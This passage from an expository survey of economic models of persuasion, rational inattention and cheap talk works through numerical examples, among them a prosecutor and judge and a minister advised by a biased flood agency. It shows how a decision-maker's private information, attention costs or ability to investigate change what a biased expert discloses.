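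A simple rule would help the judge too. Suppose consulting the clerk is free, but she commits to asking him only if the prosecutor's evidence already makes guilt at least as likely as innocence. Weak evidence then leads to an acquittal, so the prosecutor does best by raising her belief in guilt to 0.8 for some defendants and clearing the rest. She gets 92.5 of every 100 verdicts right instead of 80. The rule would be difficult to keep, because if the prosecutor did present weak evidence, she would want to ask the clerk after all. Without a commitment, the prosecutor would expect her to give in.

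### Cheaper information and a more cautious expert

A decision-maker who can buy any kind of evidence at a price based on entropy does not need such rules. Matysková and Montes prove that with two possible truths and two actions, cheaper information never hurts her, provided the expert has something to gain from persuasion at every price. With more than two actions, cheaper information can hurt her even if she can investigate however she likes.

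In Matysková and Montes's example, the decision-maker can choose any of five actions, from −2 to 2. For instance, a minister might be able to cut the flood budget by one or two steps, leave it alone, or raise it by one or two steps. The budget is equally likely to need raising or cutting. If she knew which, the minister would move it two steps in that direction, while her adviser thinks one step is enough. In their terms, she is the extreme player and he is the conservative one. Each player's loss is the square of the distance between the action and that player's ideal.

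If the minister cannot investigate, she takes one step rather than two as long as she is at most 87.5 percent sure of the direction. The adviser therefore tells her just enough to make her 87.5 percent sure. She would go further than he wants if he told her everything, and would go the wrong way more often if he told her less.

Once she can investigate, 87.5 percent is too close to the edge. She is undecided between one step and two, so a small inquiry would be worth its price and might lead her to take the second step. The adviser has to leave her less sure to stop her from looking. From their solution, one can work out how the outcome changes with λ, the price of information:

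| Price of information | How sure the minister is | Minister's loss | Adviser's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| She cannot investigate | 87.5% | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 84.4% | 2.25 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 79.2% | 2.67 | 0.83 |
| Below about 6 | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |

The minister doesn't investigate at any of these prices. As information gets cheaper, she at first learns less from her adviser without gaining anything in return, and both are worse off. At a price of about 6, he can no longer stop her from investigating and going two steps, so he tells her everything. A minister with a moderate ability to investigate would be better off with no such ability or a much greater one.

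If their views are reversed, so that the minister prefers one step and the adviser two, the price makes no difference. She would not take two steps even if she knew the truth, so he gains nothing by holding back and tells her everything to keep her from going the wrong way. Whether she should worry about cheap information therefore depends on which of them would react more strongly to the truth.

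### Experts who do not know what she can find out

In the models so far, the expert knows what the decision-maker could find out and what it would cost her. Dworczak and Pavan (2022), in *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best*, consider an expert who has a best guess about the decision-maker's other sources but does not trust it. For each disclosure rule, he works out his worst outcome across all the further information she might receive. He keeps only the rules with the best worst case, then picks the one that would do best if his guess were right.

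They illustrate this with another example about a prosecutor. Half of the defendants are innocent, a quarter have committed a misdemeanour and a quarter a felony. The judge convicts if she is at least two-thirds sure of guilt. Say that the shortest sentence is 2 years, which she gives if she is certain the crime was a misdemeanour, and the longest is 10 years, which she gives if a guilty defendant is at least as likely to have committed a felony as a misdemeanour. The prosecutor wants the longest possible sentences, and his best guess is that the judge will hear from nobody else.

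If he trusted that guess, he would clear half of the innocent defendants and group everyone else together. The judge would be exactly two-thirds sure that each person in the group was guilty and would give them all 10 years, for an average of 7.5 years across all defendants. But a hostile witness could undo this by identifying a few of the felons. The judge would then be less than two-thirds sure that each person in the rest of the group was guilty, and she would acquit them all.

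Telling the judge everything would guarantee the prosecutor an average sentence of 3 years. Dworczak and Pavan show that he can do better without giving up that guarantee if he identifies every innocent defendant but does not say which of the guilty committed felonies. The average is then 5 years if no witness appears. The most damaging thing a witness could do is reveal which crime each person committed, which would bring the average back to 3. So a prosecutor who fears unknown sources separates the innocent from the guilty, because a little extra information could lose him convictions if he grouped them together, but he can still leave the judge unsure which of the two crimes a guilty defendant committed.

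In the original case, where a defendant is simply guilty or innocent, the prosecutor reveals everything by the same reasoning. Suppose he raised the judge's belief in guilt to 0.9 for a group of defendants. A hostile witness could confirm the guilt of most of them and leave the judge's belief just under 0.5 for the rest, so the prosecutor would get fewer convictions than if he had told the truth. The same is true of any belief short of certainty. If the prosecutor knows nothing about the judge's sources, the judge could therefore get all 100 verdicts right even without having any.

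Dworczak and Pavan find that, under fairly mild conditions, an expert who weighs the worst case against his best guess behaves in the same way if he gives the worst case enough weight, but might not if he gives it less. *Persuasion with unknown beliefs* (2022) considers an expert who does not know the decision-maker's initial beliefs. He hedges by winning approval in more states of the world but with lower probability in each. Making him more uncertain about those beliefs can hurt both him and the decision-maker.

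In the preliminary draft *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion*, Kitano and Yanagita (2026) ask what pattern of choices would show that an expert fears further information in this way. Their expert judges each disclosure by the worst outcome that could follow if the decision-maker learned more than he told her. One of their conditions is that the further information he fears she might get after a disclosure does not depend on which actions are available to her. They also assume that she learns nothing if he discloses nothing. This assumption makes sense if she can learn more only by verifying his claims or combining them with other data, but it would not fit a judge who could find a witness by herself.

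In one example, the expert uses disclosure to keep the decision-maker from learning more. An app store shares data about its customers with a developer, who could use some kinds of data to charge them more. Privacy rules limit how much the developer can learn about a customer in total. To protect its customers, the store gives the developer harmless data up to that limit, so the developer can't go on to learn anything sensitive.

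Fact-checking may also expose the whole truth with probability p, whatever the expert has disclosed. The expert's expected payoff is then (1 − p) times what his disclosure would earn him unchecked, plus p times what full disclosure would earn him. If full disclosure is the outcome he likes least, he assumes the highest p he thinks possible. Since this p is the same for every disclosure rule, he ranks the rules as he would without fact-checking. He expects to gain less from persuasion, but he doesn't disclose any more.

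The judge's check works differently because she can decide whether to use it after seeing how strong the evidence is. If the court instead checked half of all cases at random, the prosecutor would run the same investigation as with no checks, and the judge would get 85 of every 100 verdicts right. When she can choose to check any case at a cost of 0.1, she gets almost 97 right without checking any.

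## When the decision-maker's attention is the scarce resource

The judge could order a check and learn things the prosecutor had kept from her. Many decision-makers cannot do this, and cannot even take in everything the expert gives them. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Jain and Whitmeyer, 2020) cites an estimate that a doctor would need 600 hours to skim one month's research relevant to general practice.

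Models of rational inattention assume that reading takes effort and let the decision-maker choose how much to read. She can learn at most what the expert discloses, and she may stop reading before she has learned all of it. The expert therefore doesn't have to worry about what else she might discover, as he does in the model by Matysková and Montes, where she can go on learning after he has finished.

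### A briefing with two issues

An adviser who only wants good decisions may still do better to withhold some information, even though the decision-maker can skip whatever she doesn't need. In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) study an adviser who cares about the quality of her decisions but not about the effort they take. They show that full disclosure is sure to be best only if there is a single issue. If the only question is whether a defendant is guilty, a judge can use information only to separate guilt from innocence, so the adviser should tell her everything. With several issues, she also chooses which ones to study, and she may neglect the ones that matter most for the decision.

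*Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2022) gives a version simple enough to work through by hand. For example, an official might brief a minister on 360 flood schemes. Of their budgets, 120 should go up by one step, 120 should go down by one step, and 120 are already right. The minister can move each budget by up to one step in either direction, and she loses the square of her error on each. The briefing therefore covers two issues: whether a budget is wrong, and in which direction.

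Her belief about a scheme is a list of three probabilities, for "raise", "no change" and "cut". Attention costs her κ times the squared distance between her beliefs before and after reading. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that she reads a briefing like this in full only if, for each pair of messages that recommend neighbouring actions,

(difference in action)² ≥ κ × (distance between beliefs)²

Take κ = 2/3. If the official labels every scheme correctly, "raise" and "no change" lead to actions one step apart, so the left side is 1. The beliefs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Their squared distance is 2, so the right side is 4/3, which is larger, and distinguishing "raise" from "no change" isn't worth the effort. The minister therefore reads only for direction and sorts the schemes into 180 that lean towards a raise and 180 that lean towards a cut. Each group includes 60 budgets that were already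 right, and she moves every budget by two-thirds of a step.

Now suppose the official moves 15 of the raises and 15 of the cuts into the "no change" pile, and tells her this but not which ones he moved. The errors in the pile balance, so her best action there is still to do nothing. But her belief about a scheme in the pile is now (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and its squared distance from certainty that the scheme needs a raise is only 1.46. The right side falls to 0.97, and she reads the whole briefing.

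| Briefing | Loss from wrong budgets | Cost of attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, if she read everything | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| Correct labels, read as she prefers | 80 | 53 | 133 |
| Thirty schemes mislabelled | 30 | 126 | 156 |

The official prefers to mislabel thirty schemes because he counts only the loss from wrong budgets. The minister must be worse off by her own reckoning, because she could have read the correct briefing in a way that left her just as well informed as the altered one does. Whether he is right to mislabel them depends on whose losses matter. If the public bears the cost of wrong budgets and pays the minister to read, his measure may be the better one.

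Lipnowski and colleagues call this downplaying, because the official presents some schemes that need a change as if they probably didn't. They find that exaggerating works better when attention takes more effort. At κ = 1, he could group the correct budgets with the cuts, so that she sees 120 schemes marked "raise" and 240 marked "cut or no change". She would raise the first group by a full step and cut the second by half a step. The loss would be 60, while correct labels would still produce a loss of 80.

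### A judge who might not read the report

The possibility that a decision-maker won't read a biased expert's report can protect her. The prosecutor's original report either cleared a defendant or left the judge exactly 50 percent sure of guilt, so she did no better by following it than by acquitting everyone. If reading it takes any effort, she will leave it unread and acquit everyone. To get any convictions, the prosecutor has to make the report useful enough to justify that effort.

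Jain and Whitmeyer describe a model of this kind by the economist Dong Wei, with two possible truths, two actions and one expert who always wants the same action. The decision-maker can skim, which leaves her less certain but costs her less. Suppose attention costs the judge k times the average squared change in her belief, on a scale where a right verdict is worth 1. Solving the model for her case gives these results:

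| Cost of attention (k) | Belief in guilt when she convicts | Convictions per 100 | Right verdicts per 100 | Right verdicts minus attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 51.2 | 78.8 | 74.5 |
| 0.82 | 0.70 | 42.7 | 87.1 | 77.3 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 36.8 | 84.7 | 75.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 22.5 | 79.0 | 72.0 |
| 2.5 | none | 0 | 70 | 70 |

As the cost of attention rises, the judge at first does better, even after subtracting the cost of reading, because the prosecutor has to give her stronger evidence. Beyond a cost of about 0.82, making the evidence even stronger would lose him too many convictions, so he instead makes the report easier to absorb by leaving some doubt about the defendants it clears. The judge then starts to acquit guilty people. At a cost of 2.5, no report is worth reading.

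A judge who finds reading moderately tiresome therefore does better than one who reads everything without effort, although neither has any information of her own. The prosecutor still withholds a lot. With the effort of reading set at 0.82, the judge would read all of a complete report and, after subtracting her effort, end up with the equivalent of about 83 right verdicts instead of 77.

Her gain depends on being able to skim. Suppose she had to read either the whole report or none of it, and the effort of reading was as bad for her as 0.1 wrong verdicts per case. The prosecutor would raise her belief to 0.6 when he wanted a conviction. She would get 80 verdicts right instead of 70, but the effort of reading would cancel out the benefit of avoiding ten mistakes.

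The judge could still gain if the prosecutor didn't know how busy she was. Suppose the effort of reading is equivalent to losing 0.05 of a correct verdict for half of all judges and 0.15 for the other half. The prosecutor does best to write for the busier judges, by raising their belief to two-thirds. All the judges then get 85 verdicts right, which is equivalent to 80 for the less busy ones after subtracting the effort of reading. A judge therefore benefits from private information about her own workload, even though it is unrelated to the defendant's guilt.

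In Dall'Ara's model, the decision-maker also has private information, and her effort determines how likely she is to take in the expert's disclosure. The expert therefore has to attract her attention before he can change her mind. In the applications in the 2026 version of the paper, his best strategy involves censoring favourable states, much as it would if she were fully attentive but he didn't know her priorities.

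### Simple messages and detailed ones

Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, ask whether an adviser should give the boss all the details or just an executive summary. The boss needs effort to decipher the adviser's message, including any noise in it, whereas in the model by Lipnowski and colleagues the effort goes into learning about the world from the available data. In Bloedel and Segal's model, the boss has to approve or reject a proposal, and a mistake is worse if the proposal is very good or very bad than if it is close to break-even.

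Bloedel and Segal (2021) find in *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent* that an adviser who shares the decision-maker's aims should describe low-stakes proposals exactly and group medium-stakes proposals with high-stakes ones. Suppose one proposal would gain 2 million pounds and another 10 million. If the decision-maker can tell which one a memo is about, she will take less care over the smaller and may reject it by mistake. If the memo could be about either, she will read it as carefully as the average gain of 6 million deserves. She may be slightly less careful about the larger proposal, but Bloedel explains in *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* that such grouping increases her total attention and the overall quality of her decisions.

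The adviser cannot simply tell her to approve or reject, because she would sometimes ignore the recommendation. He has reason to simplify only because she decides how much effort to make. Bloedel and Segal show that if she had a fixed amount of attention and always used all of it, he should disclose everything and let her choose what to read.

Even an adviser who shares the boss's aims needs to be able to commit to his rule. Otherwise he would be tempted to exaggerate the stakes to make her read more carefully, and she would learn to discount what he said. Bloedel and Segal find that he could then convey, at most, whether the proposal was worth approving. The flood agency's advice became vague because it wanted a bigger barrier, but this adviser has the same problem only because he wants the boss to pay more attention than she would like.

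An adviser with different aims may do the opposite and distract her with detail. Bloedel and Segal's example is an online retailer that profits from every sale, whatever the product's quality. Its best strategy includes giving detailed information about products the customer would rather not buy. The boss's two proposals suggest why this could work. If the retailer grouped its slightly bad products with its terrible ones, customers would read carefully to avoid a serious mistake. If it describes each slightly bad product separately, a mistake about any one of them does little harm, so customers read less carefully and buy some.

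Decision-makers therefore can't judge an adviser's good faith by how detailed his report is. An adviser with nothing to hide may write a short report to direct their attention to the decisions that matter.

### Hiding a fact among irrelevant ones

Persson (2017), in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, shows how an expert can hide evidence even when a law forces him to reveal all of it. In the model, a customer will buy a product unless she learns something bad about it. Only one topic matters, but she doesn't know which, and she has time to study only two. The law requires the seller to mention the topic that matters, and he responds by adding irrelevant ones.

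If the customer chooses two topics at random, she is certain to find the right one when there are only two, but her chance falls to 10 percent with 20 topics and 1 percent with 200. She could search the list for the right one before studying anything, but that also takes effort, and searching becomes less worthwhile as the list grows. If extra topics cost the seller almost nothing, she ends up no better informed than she would be without the law. Persson cites a Pew Health Group analysis of checking accounts at the ten largest US banks, which found that the median disclosure statement was 111 pages.

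Persson finds that if a regulator requires short, clear statements, the seller may complicate the product itself. A landlord can split the rent into separate charges for maintenance, parking, laundry and moving in. Each charge is easy to understand, but a tenant who has time to study only two of them will learn too little to change her mind.

The seller behaves this way because the customer buys by default. If she bought only after learning something good about the product, he would want her to understand it and would keep it simple. Similarly, applicants have a reason to send long files to an official who approves applications unless she finds a fault, but a reason to be clear if she rejects them unless convinced.

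A little independent information could defeat the long list. The customer only needs someone to tell her which topic matters, not a second opinion on the product. This would help less with the landlord, because he has spread the bad news across all his charges.

### Competition for attention

Persson also considers a decision-maker whom many experts approach, each promoting a different action. When she is hard to approach, only experts with good proposals do so, and she can choose among them at random. As approaching her gets easier, experts with poor proposals join in, and she has to work to sort them out. Eventually there are so many that she gives up sorting and goes back to choosing at random, now mostly from poor proposals. Although each expert has a good reason to approach her, together they leave her worse off. Persson points to experiments from the 1970s by Jacoby and colleagues,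 in which people with a great deal of information became worse at picking the best product and spent less time on it.

Jain and Whitmeyer reach a more hopeful conclusion about two sellers who compete for one buyer. The products are equally likely to be good, and the buyer must spend effort to absorb what each seller discloses. If this takes enough effort, she will study only one product, then buy it if she likes what she learns and buy the other if she doesn't.

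If the seller whose product the buyer plans to study withholds information, she can study his rival's product instead and make an equally good choice, so he gains nothing by withholding. There is therefore an equilibrium in which the sellers let her learn as much as she would if she controlled the information herself. This does not happen if studying a product takes little or no effort, because she may then want to study both, and full disclosure by both sellers is no longer an equilibrium. In Wei's model, which has only one seller, the seller always restricts what the buyer can learn.

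The two models differ in how easily the decision-maker can find another expert worth listening to. Jain and Whitmeyer's buyer has exactly two sellers of similar standing and can turn freely from one to the other. Persson's decision-maker has to find the good experts in a growing crowd, and may do better by limiting who can approach her, even if that means missing some good proposals.

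## How private information can silence an expert

The judge never did worse with a clerk than without one, because the prosecutor had to commit to an investigation in advance. In cheap talk the expert makes no such commitment, and a decision-maker's own information may be worth less than the advice she loses by having it.

### Three possible budgets

Moreno de Barreda (2024), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. Applied to the flood barrier, the example has a right budget of 0, 1/2 or 1, in units of 100 million pounds, and the minister initially thinks all three are equally likely. The agency knows the right budget and wants her to spend 1/3 of a unit more than that. As before, each party's loss is the square of the distance between the actual budget and its ideal budget.

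Without the notebooks, the agency can't credibly report the exact figure. If the truth were 0, it would claim 1/2, which is closer than 0 to the 1/3 it wants. But it can credibly say whether the figure is 0. If it says no, the minister spends 3/4, halfway between the two remaining figures. When the true figure is 0, the agency admits it, because spending 0 is only 1/3 less than it wants, while spending 3/4 is 5/12 more. The minister makes no error a third of the time and misses by 1/4 otherwise, so her expected payoff is −2/3 × (1/4)², or −1/24.

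Now give her the notebooks, which point to one of the three figures with these probabilities:

| Notebooks point to | If the true figure is 0 | If it is 1/2 | If it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.7 |

Suppose the true figure is 0 and the agency claims that it is 1/2 or 1. With probability 0.7, the notebooks point to 0. They never do that when the right figure is 1, so the minister settles on 1/2. Otherwise they point to 1/2, and she spends 0.65, because this reading is more likely if the figure is 1/2 than if it is 1. The agency's expected loss from exaggerating is

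0.7 × (1/2 − 1/3)² + 0.3 × (0.65 − 1/3)² ≈ 0.05

Telling the truth would lower the expert's payoff by (1/3)², or about 0.11. The expert would therefore claim a high figure whatever it knew, so the minister learns nothing from the claim. She has only her notebooks to go on, and her expected payoff falls to −6/85.

| What the minister can use | Expected payoff | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1/6 | 41 million |
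| Notebooks, with no useful advice | −6/85 | 27 million |
| Advice, with no notebooks | −1/24 | 20 million |
| Notebooks and the original advice | −0.028 | 17 million |

The notebooks would have cut her typical error by about 4 million pounds if the agency had gone on advising her as before, but instead they increase it by about 6 million. The agency is also worse off, because its expected loss always equals hers plus the square of its bias.

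The minister can't solve the problem by planning to ignore the notebooks, because once she has read them, using them is always in her interest, and the agency knows it. Moreno de Barreda contrasts this case with models of several experts, where the decision-maker can always ignore one of them.

### Why exaggeration becomes cheaper

With squared losses, the agency's expected loss from any report has two parts:

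(average budget − agency's ideal)² + variance of the budget

When the true figure is 0 and the agency exaggerates, the notebooks lower the average budget from 0.75 to 0.545, much closer to the 1/3 the agency wants. The first part of the agency's loss falls from 0.174 to 0.045. Moreno de Barreda calls this the information effect.

The second part rises from zero to about 0.005 because the agency doesn't know whether she will spend 0.5 or 0.65. This increase is the risk effect, which discourages vague reports because the notebooks can change the budget less when the report is precise, but here it is far too small to matter.

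Both effects also arise when the right budget can be anything from 0 to 100 million. Without notebooks, an agency with a bias of 10 million and a true figure of 30 million is indifferent between reporting "under 30" and "over 30". The second report covers a much wider range, so a minister with notebooks will rely on them more when she hears it, and she will tend to set a budget below 65 million, the midpoint of that range. The agency therefore prefers to report "over 30". For it to be indifferent at the boundary, the boundary has to move below 30, which makes the longer interval even longer and the advice less useful.

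Moreno de Barreda proves that a more accurate signal makes the advice worse in this way if the signal's errors are uniformly distributed, and her calculations show the same pattern for normally distributed errors. Two further results hold for a broad class of signals with errors symmetric around the truth:

- For any such signal, a large enough bias ends communication, even though the same bias would have allowed some useful advice without the signal.
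- For any bias, however small, a sufficiently accurate signal ends communication.

The first result follows from a borderline case. Without notebooks, advice becomes impossible at a bias of 25 million. An agency with that bias and a true figure of 0 wants 25 million. It gets 0 if it admits the truth and 50 million if it says nothing, and it dislikes these equally. Any informative notebooks would pull the 50 million towards 0, so the agency would strictly prefer to say nothing, even if its bias were slightly less than 25 million.

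A minister with very accurate notebooks hardly needs the agency, so the second result is not as alarming as it sounds. Her notebooks can hurt her when they are accurate enough to make the agency's advice worse but not accurate enough to replace it. With a bias of 5 million, the agency's three intervals meet at about 13 and 47 million. If the errors in her notebooks are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 million, the boundaries move to about 9 and 39 million. The poorer advice on its own would raise her typical error from 12.6 to 14.6 million, and using the notebooks as well brings it back only to 12.7 million.

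That is a very small loss, though it comes from free and unbiased information. In this example, the notebooks help her only if the standard deviation of their errors is below about 17 million, and the agency stops advising her when the standard deviation is below about 9 million. If the errors are uniformly distributed, the notebooks harm her only if their largest possible error is between about 30 and 34 million.

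The loss can exceed the gain partly because the boundaries depend on agencies whose true figures lie at the edges of the intervals. The notebooks change the budget most in those cases, while the minister's benefit is an average over all cases. The result also depends on how much the expert dislikes uncertainty. Moreno de Barreda gives an example of a much more risk-averse expert who says slightly more when the decision-maker has a signal.

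### Extreme or moderate

Moreno de Barreda studies only equilibria in which the agency says which interval contains the right figure. Chen (2009), in *Communication with Two-sided Asymmetric Information*, shows that an expert facing an informed decision-maker may instead say whether the case is extreme or moderate. In her example, the bias is 15 million and the minister has a weak signal that reads either "high" or "low". The agency sends one message if the right figure is below about 11 million or above about 90 million, and another if it lies in between.

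An agency that knows the figure is very low expects the minister's signal to be "low", so it can leave her to use her own judgement. It can do the same when the figure is very high, because it then expects her signal to be "high". When the figure is in the middle, the agency is less sure of her signal and prefers a message that leads to a moderate budget either way. Chen compares this to an estate agent who leaves the decision to the homeowner when an offer is very good or very bad, but presses for a sale when it is middling.

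The minister does worse in this equilibrium than she would with advice and no signal. By Chen's figures, her typical error rises from about 21 million to 27 million. The example also has an ordinary equilibrium with two intervals, in which the signal makes her only negligibly worse off.

### Advice that matters only when sources disagree

In Moreno de Barreda's model, an expert with a small enough bias can still give some advice unless the decision-maker's signal is very accurate. Ishida and Shimizu (2009), in *Cheap Talk with an Informed Receiver*, find a starker result when the decision-maker has only two options. Suppose the minister must choose between a concrete wall and an earth bank. Only one suits the river, and each is equally likely to be the right choice. Both parties get 1 if she chooses correctly. The agency gets an extra 0.1 if she builds the wall, and she gets an extra 0.1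 if she builds the bank. The agency therefore wants the bank only if it is at least 55 percent sure that the bank is right, while the minister wants it if she is at least 45 percent sure.

The agency's survey identifies the right choice 80 percent of the time, and her notebooks do so 77 percent of the time. Say the survey favours the bank, and the agency considers recommending the wall anyway. If the notebooks also favour the bank, the minister, who takes the recommendation at face value, will think the bank has a 46 percent chance of being right and will build it regardless. The false recommendation changes her choice only if the notebooks favour the wall. In that case the two sources conflict, and the probability that the bank is right is

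0.8 × 0.23 / (0.8 × 0.23 + 0.2 × 0.77) ≈ 0.54

This is below the 55 percent that the agency requires, so it prefers to lie. Ishida and Shimizu describe the decision-maker as a gatekeeper who rejects the recommendations that her own evidence contradicts, which are the ones most likely to be harmful. The expert can then ignore the damage a badly wrong lie would do and consider only the cases where the evidence is nearly balanced and his own preference can decide the outcome.

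If e is the expert's accuracy, r is the decision-maker's and b is the extra payoff each gets from a favourite option, no advice is possible when r is below e but

r > βe / ((1 − e) + β(2e − 1)), where β = (1 − b)/2

With b = 0.1 and e = 0.8, the right side is 0.36/0.47, or about 0.77. If the minister's notebooks are slightly less accurate than that, she follows the agency's recommendation every time and is right in 80 percent of cases. Once their accuracy rises just above 77 percent, she gets no useful recommendation and is right in only about 77 percent of cases. She does better than a minister with no notebooks only if hers are more than 80 percent accurate.

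Reducing the bias narrows this range but does not eliminate it. With b = 0.01, advice collapses once her accuracy reaches about 0.797. When the sources conflict, the odds get closer to even as her accuracy approaches the agency's, so any bias is eventually enough to make the agency lie.

This result depends on the decision-maker having only two options. Ishida and Shimizu note that if she can choose from a continuous range of actions, as with a budget, and the expert's signal takes only a few values, truthful advice is possible whenever the expert's bias is small enough. In their example, her notebooks would also have added almost nothing to truthful advice, because they are less accurate than the expert and she should usually follow the expert when the two disagree.

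### Worse advice but better decisions

Lai (2014), in *Expert advice for amateurs*, considers a decision-maker who knows only whether the right figure is above or below a threshold that the expert can't see. For example, the minister might know that the barrier needs more than 60 million. Lai finds that the advice becomes more biased and that some decision-makers are worse off because of what they know. In Lai's examples with a moderately biased expert, however, the decision-maker gains on average across the thresholds she might have.

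In an online appendix, Lai sorts advice by how it relates to what the decision-maker already knows. If she knows that the figure is above 10 million, the agency's advice that it is under 30 million complements her knowledge by narrowing the range to between 10 and 30 million. Advice that it is over 30 million makes her own knowledge unnecessary. If she knows that the figure is above 60 million, she learns nothing new from "over 30 million" and knows that "under 30 million" is false.

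Lai's condition for the boundary has a simple solution if losses are squared, every threshold is equally likely and the agency uses two intervals. The longer interval exceeds the shorter one by six times the bias, instead of four times as in the standard model. With a bias of 10 million, the boundary moves from 30 to 20, so the agency advises the minister as if its bias were 15 million. Her typical error nevertheless falls:

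| What the minister can use | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Her threshold, with no advice | 20.4 million |
| Advice, with no threshold | 17.6 million |
| Her threshold and the poorer advice | 16.2 million |
| Her threshold and the original advice | 14.3 million |

The poorer advice removes more than half of what she could have gained. Whether a particular minister gains depends on where her threshold falls. If it is 60 million, it divides the long upper interval in half, and her typical error is about 11 million. If it is 10 million, she learns little from it that the agency wouldn't tell her, and her typical error is about 21 million. She is worse off whenever the threshold is below about 29 million or above about 91 million.

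### Staying uninformed

A decision-maker does better to refuse private information when it is worth less to her than the advice she would lose by having it. But once the expert has spoken, more information can only help her. In the example with three possible budgets, a minister who had promised not to read the notebooks could get the agency's frank advice and then read them in secret, which would cut her typical error from 20 million to 17 million. Since the agency can foresee this, it will advise her frankly only if she can't break her promise, perhaps because she has burned the notebooks.

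The agency also has to know that the decision-maker has given up her private information. Chen finds that a decision-maker may choose to stay ignorant if she can't acquire a signal secretly. If she could, the agency would have reason to suspect that she had one even when she didn't, and staying ignorant would gain her nothing.

Making the information expensive is not a reliable substitute. The judge facing the prosecutor did better when her clerk charged a moderate fee than when he worked for free. Under cheap talk, a moderate price can make the problem worse, because the minister will pay for more information only after a vague report. If the agency's bias is 10 million, a report of "under 30" might leave her certain enough to set the budget at once, while "over 30" leads her to pay for the notebooks. An agency whose true figure is near 30 would like her to read them, and can get her to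 do so only by exaggerating. Moreno de Barreda proves that for biases between about 8 and 25 million, there is a range of prices at which the minister gets worse advice than if the notebooks were free.

Another way to commit is to hand the decision to the expert. She notes that Dessein and others have studied this option. An agency with a bias of 10 million would then overspend by exactly 10 million, a smaller error than the minister makes when she decides with its advice. In the example with three budgets, however, the agency would overspend by 33 million, and the minister would do better to decide using only her notebooks.

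### Telling the expert what one knows

The minister might instead tell the agency what her notebooks show, so that it no longer has to guess. In the example with three budgets, the agency still has reason to exaggerate. If the true figure is 0, exaggerating gets it a budget of 1/2 when the notebooks point to 0 and 0.65 when they point to 1/2. Both are closer to the 1/3 it wants than the 0 it would get by telling the truth. If the notebooks point to 1, the minister already knows that the figure isn't 0, but an agency whose true figure is 1/2 will claim that it is 1.

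Even when sharing would affect the advice, the agency may have no reason to believe what the minister tells it. If it thinks her notebooks read "high", it expects her to spend more after any report, which makes exaggeration riskier. In Chen's example with a bias of 15 million, the boundary between the two reports would be at 25 million if the agency knew the notebooks read "high" and at about 13 million if it knew they read "low". The higher boundary divides the range more evenly and gives her better advice. A minister whose notebooks read "low" could cut her typical error from about 22 million to 18 million by pretending they read "high". So she would say "high" whatever they showed. Chen proves that, under mild conditions, no equilibrium exists in which the decision-maker truthfully reveals her signal by talk alone.

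She could avoid this by showing the agency the notebooks, but in Chen's example that barely changes her typical error, which is about 21 million whether she has no notebooks, keeps them private or shares them. More generally, Chen (2012) finds in *Value of public information in sender–receiver games* that a better public signal need not make the decision-maker better off under cheap talk, because the expert may respond by saying less. In Kolotilin's model, where the expert can commit, more public information never hurts the decision-maker.

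In *Two-sided Strategic Information Transmission*, Chiba and Hori (2020) study a case in which the decision-maker can credibly reveal some of what she knows. The two parties know about different things. For instance, the minister might know how many homes are at risk and the agency how much protection each one needs, so that the right budget is the product of the two. In one equilibrium, she tells the agency whether the number of homes is moderate or extreme, and it believes her, but it still divides its own reports at the same point as it would if she had said nothing. If either message had made the agency more forthcoming, she would have sent that message every time. They show that in the equilibria that are best for her, having private information improves the advice she gets, but nothing she says does.

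## When private information draws out more truthful advice

The lock-keeper's notebooks measured the same thing as the agency's survey, so they pulled an exaggerated budget back towards the right one. This made exaggeration safer for the agency and weakened its advice. Moreno de Barreda expects this effect whenever the decision-maker's information is a substitute for the expert's. In other cheap-talk models, her information works differently and leads the expert to tell her more.

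### Reports that lead to gambles

An agency that always wants a bigger barrier can still give credible advice when the decision-maker has private information, as examples in Seidmann's (1990) *Effective cheap talk with conflicting interests* show. Without that information, the agency would make whichever report led to the bigger barrier, whatever it knew. Moreno de Barreda explains that the information lets the decision-maker tell apart experts who rank the actions in the same order but rank gambles over those actions differently.

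A made-up example shows how this can work. The agency knows whether the ground is soft or firm, and the minister knows whether many or few homes are at risk. On soft ground, only a medium barrier will do. On firm ground, she should build a large barrier for many homes and a small one for few, and the agency thinks these equally likely. It always prefers a larger barrier, but the strength of its preference depends on the ground:

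| Agency's payoff | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft ground | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Firm ground | 0 | 3 | 10 |

If the agency reports soft ground, it gets a medium barrier for certain. If it reports firm ground, it gets a gamble between a small barrier and a large one, worth 5 on average. It prefers the medium barrier when the ground is soft and the gamble when the ground is firm, so it tells the truth. A minister who knew nothing about the homes would answer each report with a single size of barrier, so the agency would always make the report that led to the larger one.

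This works only if her information stays private. The agency would always report firm ground if it knew that many homes were at risk, and soft ground if it knew that few were. The number of homes is also independent of how firm the ground is, and Chen notes that the two parties' signals are independent in Seidmann's model too.

### Two halves of an answer

In *Information transmission when the informed party is confused*, Watson (1996) considers an expert and a decision-maker with complementary information. The expert does not know which action is best even for himself, so he prefers to reveal what he knows.

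Suppose the minister must build on the north or south bank of a river. The agency's survey shows A or B, and her own records show 1 or 2. The north bank is right for A1 and B2, and the south bank for A2 and B1. The agency gets a payoff of 1 if she chooses correctly, plus a bonus if she builds on the north bank. If her records are equally likely to show 1 or 2, she will build on the north bank half the time whatever the agency reports. A false report would not make the bonus more likely, and it would ensure that she chose the wrong bank, so the agency tells the truth however large the bonus is.

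The agency's calculation changes if it has some idea of what the minister knows. If it thinks her records show 1 with probability 0.7, reporting A when the survey shows B raises the chance of a northern barrier from 30 to 70 percent. The agency gains 0.4 of the bonus and loses 1, so it will lie if the bonus is more than 2.5.

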